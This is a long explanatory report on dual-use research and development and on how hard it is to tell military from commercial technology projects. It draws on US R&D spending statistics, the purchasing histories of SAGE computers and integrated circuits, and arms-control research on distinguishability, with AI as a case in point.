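# Dual-use R&D and the difficulty of telling military from commercial technology projects

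## What dual-use means and what it is to judge a project's purpose

Dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications. Satellite navigation guides missiles as well as taxis, and software that detects people in video works on footage from a shopping centre or from a drone over a battlefield. Much modern technology, especially AI and surveillance software, passes between military and civilian use with little or no change. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular research or engineering project is military or commercial. Governments need to judge this when they license exports and when they count their spending on defence research. Engineers need to judge it earlier, and with less information, when they decide whether to take a job.

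### Research, development and dual use

The standard definitions of research and development (R&D) come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for national statisticians from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). R&D is creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. Basic research is done to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view. Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience to make new products or processes, or to improve existing ones. In one of the manual's examples, modelling how a crystal absorbs electromagnetic radiation is basic research. Studying how temperature and impurities change the absorption, in order to get a more sensitive detector,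 is applied research, and testing a new device that uses the crystal is experimental development.

The OECD warns against treating these three types as a fixed sequence, although people often call them stages. Development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product. Not all engineering is R&D. Operational trials of a fighter bomber whose systems already work together count as pre-production development, which is not R&D, unless a fault requires new experimental work.

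Statisticians sort a project into one of the three types mainly by the expected use of its results. It helps to ask how soon anyone could apply them and in how many fields. The OECD notes that the more fundamental the research, the broader its range of possible applications, and the researchers may not know what they are. The crystal could end up in a hospital scanner or a missile's seeker, and no one could tell which from the model of its absorption.

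In export control, dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can be used for both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its export regulation. US procurement law, in the text govinfo publishes, applies the term to products, services and even purchasing practices "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications". Both definitions depend on what something could be used for, not on who made it, why they made it, or whether an army has ever bought it. Knowing that a technology is dual-use is therefore not enough to determine whether a particular project is military.

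"Dual-use" also has a wider sense. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, call a technology dual-use if its main purpose is good, or at least not bad, and someone could use it to cause harm that its developers never intended. That suits their subject, since a robot can hurt people outside any war. But harmful use and military use are different things. A burglar who scouts houses with a shop-bought drone does harm that has no military involvement. Righetti and Boulanin also caution that military use is not necessarily misuse, and an army that flies food to a flooded town harms nobody. The rest of this report uses "dual-use" only in the military-and-civilian sense.

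### Four questions inside one

"Is this project military?" combines four separate questions: who pays for the work, what its makers design it for, who uses the result, and what someone could use it for. People can easily answer one and assume they have answered the others.

In an invented example, a supermarket chain pays a software firm to write a program that plans routes for its delivery vans. The programmers design it for grocery deliveries, and van drivers use it. The program could also plan routes for army supply trucks, though nobody at the firm has thought of this. Three years later the firm licenses the program, unchanged, to an army. The army is now a user, but the source of the original funding, the design aim and the range of possible uses are the same as before. Two years after that, the army pays for a new version that works without satellite signals and steers convoys away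 from roads under fire. The payer, design aim and user of this version are all military, so an engineer who has worked on the program from the start has moved from a civilian project to a military one without changing jobs. The supermarket might also want the new version, for vans that lose their signal in tunnels.

Private money can pay for work with a military aim. According to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, drone makers in Ukraine fund their own R&D up to the prototype stage before the armed forces get involved. Records of government research spending would not include this work.

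Military money can also pay for civilian work. In the Frascati manual's chapter on government budgets, the OECD tells statisticians to classify civil research financed by defence ministries under its own field, such as meteorology or health, and not under defence. A project to develop fuel cells for troops in remote, hostile places counts as defence because that is its primary objective, even though its technical content concerns energy. Some projects have several objectives. A government may back an aircraft mainly for its air force while also hoping for export sales and benefits to civil aviation. In international statistics only the primary objective counts, so the published figure does not reflect the others.

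A project's funder and its researchers may also have different objectives. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 documents from calls for research proposals that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023, and found calls for basic research that name battlefield uses. The 2024 call for one fellowship invites "blue sky" work with no specific application in mind, but requires that it bear on long-term national security. An Army call on remote sensing by laser mentions the targeting of field artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets academics think of their research as unconnected to war. They selected documents for close reading and did not measure how common such language is, and a call shows what the funder hopes for, not necessarily what the funded researchers went on to do. Still, the examples expose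 a gap in the definition of basic research as work with no particular application in view, because a researcher may have none in view while the funder has several.

Sometimes a project's developers intend both kinds of use. Longo (2026) wrote *Crisis Governance at the Joints* from within STEADFAST, a Dutch project on teams of people and drone swarms. The project's full title names both military and first-responder operations, and the Dutch Research Council, a civil funder, pays part of the cost. Classifying STEADFAST as only military or only civilian would leave out one of its two stated uses.

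Finally, the user may be someone the makers never planned for. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian firms build attack drones with Betaflight, an open-source program for controlling multi-rotor aircraft. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes a video from Palantir, a US data-analysis company, that shows an AI battlefield assistant. The assistant combines live military data with a language model from EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models openly. In the video, it builds a picture of the surroundings and proposes courses of action. Trusilo and Danks know of no evidence that EleutherAI's developers had conflict in mind. The video is weaker evidence of military use than Betaflight's record in the field, because it shows what someone could do with the model but not how much any army relied on it.

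### Spin-off and spin-on

Technology that moves from military to civilian use is called spin-off, and movement the other way is spin-on. HEC Paris, in *What future spillovers will defence tech create*, lists familiar spin-offs: research networks funded by the US defence research agency ARPA became the early Internet, and the magnetron, a component of British wartime radar, came to be used in microwave ovens. In *Dual Use Technology* (1993), a review of the policy, US Air Force colonel Bailey concluded that little technology crosses over without considerable human effort. Sometimes it also takes a buyer. The Department of Defense and NASA guaranteed a market for integrated circuits at premium prices, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma*. The same article describes a spin-on project from the 1990s, in which a federal programme paid to adapt commercial surgical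 simulators so that military surgeons could practise on shrapnel wounds. The organisers expected the improved simulators to go back into civilian emergency medicine, which would make the project spin-on and then spin-off. Spin-on matters more to armed forces now that the military share of all US R&D is far below its level in the early 1960s. In AI, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) credits the advances since the 1980s to private firms rather than the traditional defence industry. Widder and colleagues, however, call the Department of Defense arguably the field's first major investor, and still an important one. Both can be right, because private firms can make the advances while the Department funds research behind them.

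### The engineer's position

An engineer deciding whether to take a job has to judge the project's purpose from the information available at the time, before other people decide how the product will be used. A statistician can classify the project after the budget has passed, and a historian can wait to see who bought the product.

Part of the difficulty is that the applicant lacks some of the facts. The firm may be a subcontractor to the prime contractor on a government contract, and the recruiter may not mention the final customer or even know who it is. Statisticians face a similar problem. The OECD prefers to classify government R&D from funders' budgets partly because the organisations that carry out the research are the least likely source of information about a project's primary objective. A new recruit is unlikely to know more about that objective than the organisation does.

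Judging a project's purpose is also difficult because some of the facts do not exist yet. In the supermarket case, an applicant in the first year could have asked every sensible question, received honest answers, and still not learned of the army's licence, which was three years away. Fuller disclosure would help with undisclosed customers but not with future ones. A project's aims can also change, often because the funder changes them. *The Dual-Use Dilemma* recounts how the Department of Defense's dual-use programmes of the 1980s, including one on very fast integrated circuits, drifted towards dedicated military production, with some manufacturers building separate lines for the military versions. An engineer can resign when that happens, but the firm keeps the work already done.

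Trusilo and Danks hold that people who make AI systems bear some responsibility for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended it. They argue that the military potential of AI is now so widely recognised that developers cannot plead ignorance. This is their answer to the objection that nobody blames the maker of a hammer for what a buyer does with it. They add that developers can reduce their responsibility, for instance by testing what a system could do in a conflict and by monitoring for such uses.

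This may well be right as a theory of responsibility, but it is little help in choosing between jobs in civilian AI, because Trusilo and Danks think almost every civilian AI system meets the condition. Righetti and Boulanin distinguish more finely between projects, pointing out that a mature software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper, and that some uses are much easier to predict than others. It is easy to see that open software for navigating by camera could guide drone strikes, but the later uses of abstract research may not be clear to anyone. An engineer can therefore often say more than "someone could use this for anything", though there is least to say about the most fundamental work.

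### What each kind of evidence can show

Spending and purchasing records are the best source on who pays. They also show the funder's declared aim where statisticians sort budgets by objective, but they don't show what happens to a technology afterwards. Comparisons across technologies provide evidence about a technology's possible uses and its distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell its military applications from its civilian ones.

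Makers' descriptions of their own work in papers and patents are indirect evidence of the design aim. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, scored 17,952 Estonian research-funding records from 2000 to 2019 by how closely their wording resembled published research on war and on dual-use technology. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the wording moved towards that of dual-use research, but openly warlike language did not increase, so a search for the word "war" would have missed the change. However, a project can sound like dual-use research without anyone having meant it for an army, and the scores cannot distinguish such projects from those intended for military use.

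Among official tests, export-control lists deal mainly with possible uses, while a civil-only rule concerns the project's aim. Under such a rule, a funder requires the research it pays for to focus exclusively on civil applications. Contracts and company policies are the sources to check for actual and permitted users and for the dates on which these changed. Engineers' own accounts are the only evidence of what they knew about the payer, aim and customer when they were hired, and of when they learned more. Surveys can show how engineers in general regard military work, but they cannot settle any of the four questions for a particular project.

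## The military share of R&D since 1953, from spending and purchasing records

Defence accounted for more than half of all R&D spending in the United States in 1959 and accounts for roughly a tenth now. Whether this drop means that a randomly chosen engineering job is much less likely to involve military work depends on which total the percentages are based on and what statisticians leave out when they calculate them.

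### Two military shares

The "military share" can mean defence R&D as a share of all US R&D, including what firms, universities and charities fund with their own money, or as a share of federally funded R&D only. The second figure is always higher.

The military share of all US R&D for every year from 1953 to 2002 comes from the National Science Foundation's *Trends in Federal and non-federal R&D expenditures*. *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*, from the foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives the military share of federal R&D from 1955 onwards. The centre's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) revises the latest years.

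| Year | Defence as a share of all US R&D | Defence as a share of federal R&D | Non-federal funding as a share of all US R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 48.0% | no figure | 46.1% |
| 1959 | 54.3% | 83.0% | 34.6% |
| 1965 | 33.2% | 50.2% | 34.9% |
| 1980 | 24.3% | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| 1987 | 31.8% | 68.6% | 53.6% |
| 2000 | 13.5% | 51.6% | 75.0% |
| 2023 | about 11% | 51.4% | about 81% |

Defence's share of all US R&D peaked in 1959 and fell by 21 percentage points over the next six years, mostly because the space programme grew. Space rose from 2.6% of all US R&D in 1959 to 20.9% in 1965, while the combined share of defence and space fell only from 56.9% to 54.1%. Over the same period, the amount federal agencies committed to defence R&D rose from $5.6 billion to $7.3 billion.

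The share rose again during the arms build-up of the 1980s and dropped after the Cold War. It had started to climb once more by 2002, when the preliminary figure was 15.0%.

### Working out the present figure

The foundation's table stops in 2002, so the 2023 share has to be calculated from two sources. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) gives the total. The centre first put federal defence R&D for that year at $99.4 billion and has since revised it to $102.3 billion. The revised figure is 10.9% of the total, and the original is 10.6%. For 2024, defence R&D was $105.7 billion, or 10.6% of an estimated $993 billion total.

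This calculation divides defence budget authority by total R&D expenditure. Budget authority is the legal permission that Congress gives agencies to commit funds, some of which they will spend in later years. Expenditure is what laboratories, firms and universities report having spent. The defence figure also includes "R&D plant", the buildings and major equipment that research needs. Without plant, defence R&D in 2024 was $95.9 billion, or 9.7% of the total.

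A rough check avoids the mixture. The federal government paid for 18.7% of US R&D expenditure in 2024. If defence made up 53.0% of that money, as it did of federal budget authority, its share of all US R&D was 9.9%. The estimate is safe as "roughly a tenth", but not to a decimal place. Comparisons with earlier years also need some care because, in the 2023 survey, some firms stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, which lowered the national total and slightly raised the defence share.

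### Why defence's share of federal R&D is back where it was in 1966

Defence took 84.9% of federal R&D in 1955, 49.2% in 1966, 69.3% in 1986 and 51.4% in 2023. Its share of federal R&D was about the same in 2023 as in 1966, but its share of all US R&D fell by two-thirds over that period, from 32.4% to about 11%.

Defence's share of all R&D equals its share of federal R&D multiplied by the federal share of all R&D. In 1966 that was about 49% of 64%, or a little under a third. In 2023 it was about 51% of less than 19%, or just under a tenth. Defence's share fell because federal money became a much smaller part of all R&D funding, even though defence still received about half of that money.

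This happened even though federal R&D funding grew. *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), a Congressional Research Service study, found that federal funding more than doubled in constant dollars between 1960 and 2019, while business funding grew to more than fifteen times its 1960 level. As a share of GDP, however, federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86% in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business funding rose from below 1% throughout the 1960s to 2.54%.

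The military share of federal R&D had fallen from 85% to about half by 1966, and space flight contributed more to the drop than biomedical research did. According to Sargent and Gallo, space flight made up 39% of the growth in federal R&D between 1955 and 1966 and defence 42%, which leaves less than a fifth for everything else. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) attributes the drop to a surge in civilian research, mainly biomedical. That describes the present budget well, since health received $47.2 billion of federal R&D in 2024 and space only $10.2 billion.

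### The definition change of 2017

Defence R&D appeared to fall from $80.2 billion in fiscal year 2016 to $57.5 billion in 2017, while civilian R&D hardly changed. The drop came from a narrower definition of "development" in new guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' budgets. The old definition included much work on weapons that were already close to production or past it. The new one excludes preproduction work, as the OECD's does, and also demonstrations that test a finished system for a particular use. When the centre recalculated 2016 using the new definition, it found that defence R&D had risen slightly in 2017.

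The largest exclusion is what the Department of Defense calls operational systems development, which pays for upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full-rate production. In 2024 the department's research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) accounts held $148.1 billion, but the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counted only $96.7 billion of that as R&D. Operational systems development accounts for $50.6 billion of the difference. The remaining $0.9 billion went to software pilot programmes, which spend part of it on off-the-shelf commercial products.

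Adding back the missing $51 billion raises defence's share of federal R&D in 2024 from 53% to about 63%, and its share of all US R&D from about 11% to about 15%. These figures are rough, because the older definition may not have covered all of the $51 billion. They suggest that the match between 1966 and today is partly a result of the changed definition, and that the military share of all R&D has fallen somewhat less steeply than it appears. The exclusion also matters to people looking for work, because a job writing new radar software for a fighter already in service would ordinarily be considered military but may not appear in the official R&D total.

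Other choices raise the military share. US statisticians count nearly everything the Department of Defense sponsors as national defence, even where a project also serves health or space research, contrary to the OECD's advice on civil research. They also include the Department of Energy's work on nuclear weapons and naval reactors. This is why defence as a whole made up 53% of federal R&D in 2024, while the Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the Department of Defense's share at 50%.

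### Budgets for 2025 to 2027

Defence accounted for $96.7 billion, or 51.3%, of federal R&D in fiscal year 2025, according to preliminary figures. The president's proposal for 2026 would cut that to $93.4 billion but raise the share to 60.8%, because civilian R&D would fall much further, from $91.9 billion to $60.3 billion. Borges, in *Innovation Lightbulb*, puts the proposed cut to non-defence R&D at 36%. Seen alone, the higher defence share could be mistaken for a planned increase in weapons research.

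The Congressional Research Service gives a different total, $181.4 billion, for the same proposal, with 62% for the Department of Defense, because it includes advance and supplemental appropriations. The statistical centre's 2025 figures leave out money that Congress provided through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. The reconciliation law of 2025 gave national defence about $152 billion, and the department reported allocating most of it to weapon programmes in 2026. Any part of this money that paid for R&D is missing from the shares above.

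According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the department requested $343.7 billion for RDT&E for 2027, more than double the $148.1 billion of 2024. The request is not comparable with the $105.7 billion of defence R&D, which uses the narrower definition. Some of the money depends on another reconciliation bill, and by early September 2026 Congress had passed neither the defence authorisation nor the appropriation for 2027.

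If Congress granted the whole request and statisticians counted two-thirds of it as R&D, as they did in 2024, defence R&D would be about $224 billion. With all other R&D held at its 2024 level, defence would make up about 20% of the US total, a share it last had in 1994. Congress may well grant less, and business R&D will probably grow in the meantime, but defence's share evidently need not keep falling as it has since 1959.

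### The world picture

The United States paid for 69% of the world's R&D in 1960, and US defence alone for 36%. By 2019 those figures were 30% and 3.1%. Sargent and Gallo attribute the fall in the defence figure primarily to faster growth of R&D in other countries, and only partly to the growth of US business and civilian federal R&D. Their numbers can also support the view that the change within the United States contributed more to the fall. If the United States had kept its 69% of world R&D while defence's share of US R&D fell as it did, US defence would have ended at about 7% of the world total. If defence had instead kept its 1960 share of US R&D while the US share of world R&D fell to 30%, it would have ended at about 16%.

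The 3.1% understates the military share of the world's R&D because it leaves out every other country's military research, and how much that would add is hard to find out. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Research and Development Expenditures* (2020) compares countries' R&D spending in dollars adjusted for differences in prices. In 2018 the United States spent $581.6 billion, China $554.3 billion, Japan $171.3 billion, Germany $141.4 billion and Russia $41.5 billion. China's share of the global total rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 26.3% in 2018. These totals combine military and civilian work, with no separate defence figure for China or any other country on the list.

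The gap is large, since each percentage point of uncertainty about the military share of China's R&D amounts to about $5.5 billion a year. The OECD publishes government R&D budgets by objective only for its members and some other countries, and those budgets leave out R&D that firms fund themselves. Nobody can tell from these sources whether the military share of R&D has fallen as far worldwide as it has in the United States.

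### What the government bought: computers

Purchasing records, unlike R&D budgets, show who the customer was. In the early years of computing, the customer was very often the US military.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US government asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design an air-defence system for North America. The result was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of 27 centres whose computers combined radar data into one picture of the sky and worked out how best to use missiles and aircraft against an attack. IBM built the computers. According to IBM's history of the project, SAGE brought in 80% of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. The system used 56 computers at $30 million each, and by 1958 more than 7,000 employees were working on it, including salespeople and managers.

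Noble's *IBM Research Center* gives a lower figure for a longer period, reporting that US Air Force contracts, including one for the B-52 bomber, supplied over half of IBM's data-processing revenue during the 1950s. The two figures are compatible, since SAGE was most important to the company early in the decade. Federal funding also paid for the development of most of the country's early digital computers, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

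SAGE also led to a good deal of civilian technology. IBM traces its airline reservation system, Sabre, and parts of its later commercial computers to the project. So the same company, and in some cases the same designs, served air defence and then airline ticketing. An applicant could have seen from IBM's 1955 revenue that its computing work was mostly military, but not how the machines would be used ten years later.

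### What the government bought: chips

The record is more detailed for integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. They are the best historical case of a market that began as a government one and became commercial. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, collects the sales figures.

| Year | All US shipments of integrated circuits | Shipments for the federal government | Government share |
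|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The first two rows rest partly on estimates. "Government" here includes the armed forces, NASA, the Central Intelligence Agency and the bodies responsible for atomic energy and civil aviation. Including NASA matters a great deal because it made one of the two decisions that brought integrated circuits into large-scale production. NASA announced in 1962 that the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force chose them to guide the Minuteman II nuclear missile. A chip factory could therefore supply both programs at once. The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that Apollo was the largest single buyer until Minuteman overtook it in 1965.

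Commercial buyers were more cautious about integrated circuits than government agencies were. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. Government agencies took the risk, and their large orders gave manufacturers the practice that brought costs down.

Research funding shows almost the opposite. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working circuit in 1958 without government money, although he knew the government was interested. The Army, Navy and Air Force each funded a different approach to making electronics smaller, and his fitted none of them. Slomovic quotes a 1977 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found hardly any major semiconductor innovation had come directly from a defence-sponsored project. Yet she reports that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in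 mind as a customer when Kilby did the work. In terms of the four questions, the funding was private, the design aim was military, and the first users were the armed forces and NASA.

The government's share of the wider semiconductor market, which includes single transistors, peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 12% by 1977. Government purchases roughly doubled over that period, from $258 million to $536 million (not adjusted for inflation), but the whole market grew more than eightfold.

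As commercial demand grew, chip firms lost interest in military orders. The military wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation and that went through separate reliability checks. It also wanted the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, which could be decades, and its order sizes were hard to predict. The Department of Defense responded in 1979 with its programme on very fast integrated circuits. The budget grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new parts. Intel had refused to take part and was about to release a commercial chip with over a million transistors. Slomovic thought the flow of technology in electronics might already have turned from spin-off to spin-on.

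Policy followed in 1994, when the defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to stop writing special military specifications where a commercial or performance standard would do, and Congress passed a law giving commercial products preference in federal purchasing. The department has since come to depend on a commercial chip market in which it has little influence. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* calls the military market "minuscule" beside the commercial one, and gives several of the same reasons for firms' reluctance that Slomovic gave in 1988. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) treats guaranteeing the department access to even one leading-edge commercial chip factory in the United States as an open problem.

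### Whether defence R&D displaces private R&D

Military spending could change how much private firms spend on R&D, so the private and military parts of the accounts may not be independent. It could displace private R&D, for example if military projects hire away engineers or the government pays for work that firms would have done anyway. Economists call this crowding out. It could also increase private R&D, because firms build on what the government has paid for or hope to win the next contract.

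Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on industries in OECD countries and on individual firms in France. They compared privately funded R&D with the government funding that the same industry or firm had received earlier. A simple comparison would mislead, since governments may favour industries that are already growing or prop up those in trouble, so they used changes in predicted defence R&D. The prediction divides the change in a country's total defence R&D budget among industries according to how much each usually gets. This assumes that the total is driven by wars and international tensions, not by the commercial prospects of any one industry.

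They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to roughly 5% more privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in. In an industry with $1 billion of government-funded R&D and $4 billion of its own, an extra $100 million from the government would lead firms to spend about $200 million more.

The estimate may include some of the effect of weapons purchases, because an international crisis can raise orders for weapons as well as research budgets, and firms may invest because they expect those orders. The estimate is also an average over many industries and does not show whether the additional private research had a military aim.

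*Integrated circuits in military equipment* describes a far more extreme case. Its author, Robert Noyce, ran Fairchild's semiconductor division and shares the credit for inventing the integrated circuit. He wrote that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of R&D spending, and that company-sponsored research had produced much more of the new technology than direct military subsidy had. Noyce was selling circuits to the military and had reason to stress his industry's own contribution. If he was even roughly right, most of that research would appear in national statistics as private, although military money had started it and military customers were waiting for the result.

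### What a smaller military share implies for a given project

Defence has gone from 54% of US R&D to about 11%, so the average dollar of R&D is now about a fifth as likely to come from military funding. It is a mistake to conclude that any given project is also a fifth as likely to be military, and a bigger mistake if "military" means that an army will use the result.

The military share of R&D spending can fall while the amount grows, and it doesn't measure the share of projects or jobs. Sargent and Gallo describe rapid real growth in US defence R&D since 1960, so there may be as many military projects as ever, alongside many more commercial ones. Military funding is also spread unevenly across kinds of work. Defence accounted for 53% of federal R&D in 2024 but only 6% of federal basic research, because the defence department spends most of its R&D money on developing and testing equipment.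 It is still the dominant source of federal funding for engineering, according to War on the Rocks. Engineers are therefore more likely than biologists to receive military funding, and the national average is a poor guide to either field.

The more serious problem is that the accounts record who paid for the research, not who later used the result. When a firm develops a product with its own money and an army then buys it, the R&D is still counted as private, and the purchase may not appear in the R&D statistics at all. This happens on a small scale with the software pilot programmes that the statistical centre leaves out of its count, which spend part of their money on finished commercial products. Kilby's circuit is a much larger example. The research was privately funded, but the government later bought almost 90% of all the integrated circuits that US firms shipped from 1962 to 1964.

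Military money can also pay for something with no particular military use. In 1981 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up MOSIS, a service that put several chip designs on one silicon wafer so that their designers could share the cost of manufacture. University students had their designs made there, and few of them were working on weapons. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) treats MOSIS as the start of modern US chip policy.

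Averaged over the whole economy, an R&D project is probably less likely to be military now than in 1959, though by less than the fall in defence's share of R&D funding, from 54% to 11%, suggests. Suppose armed forces never used any of the 46% of R&D that defence did not pay for in 1959, although they certainly used some. For total military involvement to be as high today, nearly half of the 89% that defence does not pay for would need to have a military use. Spending records cannot rule that out, but it seems unlikely when so much private R&D goes into things like medicines and household goods.

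But the military share is an average over the whole economy, and people work in particular fields. Sargent and Gallo name artificial intelligence, computer processors, robotics, software and advanced materials as fields that commercial markets drive and that matter greatly to modern armed forces. In these fields, the growth of private R&D is the reason the Department of Defense now buys more commercial technology, as recent contracts with AI companies show. That growth lowers the military share in the statistics while giving the armed forces more to buy. A robotics engineer therefore cannot use "about a tenth" as the chance that her work will reach an army, because the figure measures funding, averaged over fields that have little in common with hers.

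Purchasing records are better evidence on that point, but they don't exist until a product is sold. In 1958 there were no sales of integrated circuits. The records are also hard to interpret once a component becomes common, because a chip maker that sells through distributors may not know which of its chips end up in a missile. By 1968 most integrated circuits went to customers outside the government, and an engineer designing a standard one could no longer tell from the sales figures who would buy it.

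## Why AI is harder to sort than warships or rockets

In 1968, neither inspecting a standard chip nor checking the sales figures was a good way to tell who was buying it, whereas a battleship's military purpose is obvious on sight. Political scientists who study arms control have compared technologies by how easily military and civilian versions can be told apart, because a treaty limiting weapons is hard to enforce unless each side can distinguish the other's weapons from its civilian goods.

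### Rating 24 weapon technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. It rates each as high or low for distinguishability and for integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Rockets, drones, firearms, biotechnology and space technology changed enough over time to need two sets of ratings, making 29 episodes in all.

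Four attributes determine the distinguishability rating. The first is physical properties, such as the large guns and heavy armour that set a warship apart from a cargo ship. The second is the development pathway, meaning how far the military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the two programmes overlap until someone starts building a weapon. The third is doctrine and deployment, which covers where and how people use the technology. The fourth is speed of conversion, meaning how quickly someone could turn the civilian version into a military one. Mounting a machine gun on a pickup truck takes little work, and the truck can carry goods again once the gun is removed.

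Integration matters because when an army uses a technology widely, an inspector sent to count one weapon under a treaty may discover weaknesses in others. Vaynman and Volpe therefore made a prediction for each combination of ratings.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space technology |
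| High | High | Agreement possible with limited inspections or none | 16 | Agreements in many cases, eight of them without inspections |
| Low | Low | Agreement possible, but probably with intrusive inspections | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Low | High | Agreement very unlikely | 5 | No agreement on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones after 2006 or space weapons after 1970; a treaty on biological weapons with serious verification problems |

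The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because these ships took a long time to build, often in plain sight. Navies rarely disguised warships, though in both world wars some sent out armed ships made to look like merchant vessels to lure submarines to the surface.

The two researchers who developed the theory rated the technologies using their own judgement, and they also judged how well each outcome supported the theory. Under their codebook, the coder weighs the attributes against one another and gives an overall grade, without a formula. The ratings also depend heavily on how the categories are drawn. Motor vehicles are rated as hard to distinguish for the whole period from 1885 to 2020, mainly because of armed pickup trucks, while armoured vehicles are treated as a separate technology with a high rating for distinguishability.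 Because the worst group contains only five episodes, the study is more useful for explaining why military and civilian versions of some technologies are hard to tell apart than as a statistical test.

### Rockets and drones

Military and civilian projects can become easier or harder to tell apart even when the engineering stays much the same. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 ballistic missile, and the United States launched early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. By 1962 US intelligence had identified the main Soviet launch facilities, but it reported that the space and missile programmes shared these facilities and used the same booster rockets.

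In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, which either side could have evaded by stockpiling space rockets and converting them later. To prevent this, the American plan required both countries to declare their booster factories, announce every launch and let inspectors see each rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused. US officials had private doubts too, since inspections might have revealed details of American warheads.

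By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles were much easier to tell apart. Space launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads. They stood on open pads at well-known sites, where crews filled them with liquid fuel and often waited for good weather. Missiles had to survive an attack and fire at short notice, so the superpowers put them in hardened silos, and later on mobile launchers, and came to rely mostly on solid fuel. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence analysts easily distinguished Soviet missiles from space launchers, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections in the arms talks of that decade.

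Better spy satellites could also explain why analysts became able to tell the rockets apart. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the change to physical differences between the rockets and to their separate development. They accept that the superpowers had other reasons to reach agreement by then, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and roughly equal nuclear forces. Those reasons help explain why the two sides signed treaties, but not why analysts could now distinguish the rockets.

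Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart because their users wanted different things from them, but drones became harder to tell apart. Until 2006 there was almost no civilian market, and a large drone that could stay over a target for hours was plainly military. That year the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and civilian makers were soon producing drones that looked much like many military models. US agencies turned the Predator, an armed military drone, into a disaster-relief aircraft by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. The most sophisticated military drones remained easy to recognise, so the low rating after 2006 does not fit every model.

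### Inspecting German factories after 1919

Inspectors cannot always tell what a factory is for, even from inside it. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production after the First World War, and the Allies sent inspectors to enforce it. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and Germany argued that it needed them to pay reparations. The inspectors were instructed to separate machinery for general use from machinery specially intended for making war material, such as gun lathes.

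Many machines could make both military and civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, report that the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Much of Germany's machine-tool industry survived, and inspectors could not tell from the machines alone what a factory was making, so they had to keep visiting unannounced to check that nobody had secretly converted it. Few countries would accept such visits unless, like Germany, they had just lost a war.

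### AI's place in the study

AI is not one of the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, excluding components, means of production, and technologies that support or improve other equipment. They gave quick ratings to a dozen examples of what they had excluded. Semiconductors and high-performance computers, which AI depends on, rated low on distinguishability and high on integration, as did electricity and the internal combustion engine. Including such technologies would have overstated the evidence for the theory, because no treaty limits them but states have had little reason to want one.

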